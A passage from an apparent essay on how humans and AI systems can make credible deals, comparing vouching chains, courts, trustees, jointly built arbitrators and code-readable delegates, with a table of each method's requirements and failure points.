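People may need an arbitrator less when they deal with each other. Leskelä suggests that humans could be much better at credibility than separately trained AI systems because humans share an evolutionary history that adapted them to social life. This doesn't make a person credible to an AI system, but an intermediary might. Leskelä describes networks in which one agent vouches for another to a third, and Weil's scheme uses people in a similar way. Each extra link adds risk. If each link independently holds 90%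 of the time, a chain of six works 53% of the time, but a chain of seven only 48%, which is too low for the AI system to cooperate in the running example.

### When a delegate adds something

| Method | What it requires | Deals it suits | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial readability | An AI system that catches planned defections much more often than it suspects honest people | Face-to-face deals with modest temptations | Deals by text, skilled liars, changes of mind |
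| Contract and court | A court with power over both sides, and someone who can sue | Work, rentals and other terms that outsiders can check afterwards | Small sums, urgent disputes |
| Trustees or trusted people | People the AI system trusts, and evidence that the contract is real | Payment long after the work | Broken promises, forged contracts |
| Jointly built arbitrator | A system far more capable than either side | Many valuable deals that share its cost | Small deals, changes of mind |
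| Readable delegate | A binding handover, and proof that the code on display is the code that runs | Moves that a machine can make with resources it controls | Labour, goodwill, wishes the delegate misunderstands |

A delegate is a poor substitute for a contract when the deal depends on what the person does later, because a delegate that can open a disk still can't do a month's work for them. Leskelä adds that an agent may be no easier to read than its principal if the two differ mainly in their incentives. He suggests training an agent for one negotiation while the other side watches.

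A delegate is most useful between strangers who will deal with each other only once. Many human bargains rely on reputation, but Leskelä warns that it is unreliable when the stakes rise over time. Someone can be honest in ten small deals in order to cheat in the large one that follows. If a delegate already controls the disk space, the AI system can rely on the delegate's code without knowing anything about the person's past.

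A delegate also helps when no court has power over both sides, or when a court would act too late, because the delegate acts at once and nobody has to sue. It still depends on the storage company to keep the person locked out.

A delegate is hardest to replace with other methods when the terms depend on the AI system's code. Suppose the person wants to cooperate only if the AI system's program would cooperate with every program that cooperates with it. An expert could study the code and advise the person, but the AI system couldn't verify that the person would follow the advice. A contract could include the condition, but a court would have to work out afterwards how the program would have treated opponents it never faced. If the condition is simple enough to prove, a delegate can check it before moving, and the AI system can confirm from the delegate's code that it will do so. A short, ordinary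 contract can cover a deal with no such condition, such as renting out a disk for a fixed price.
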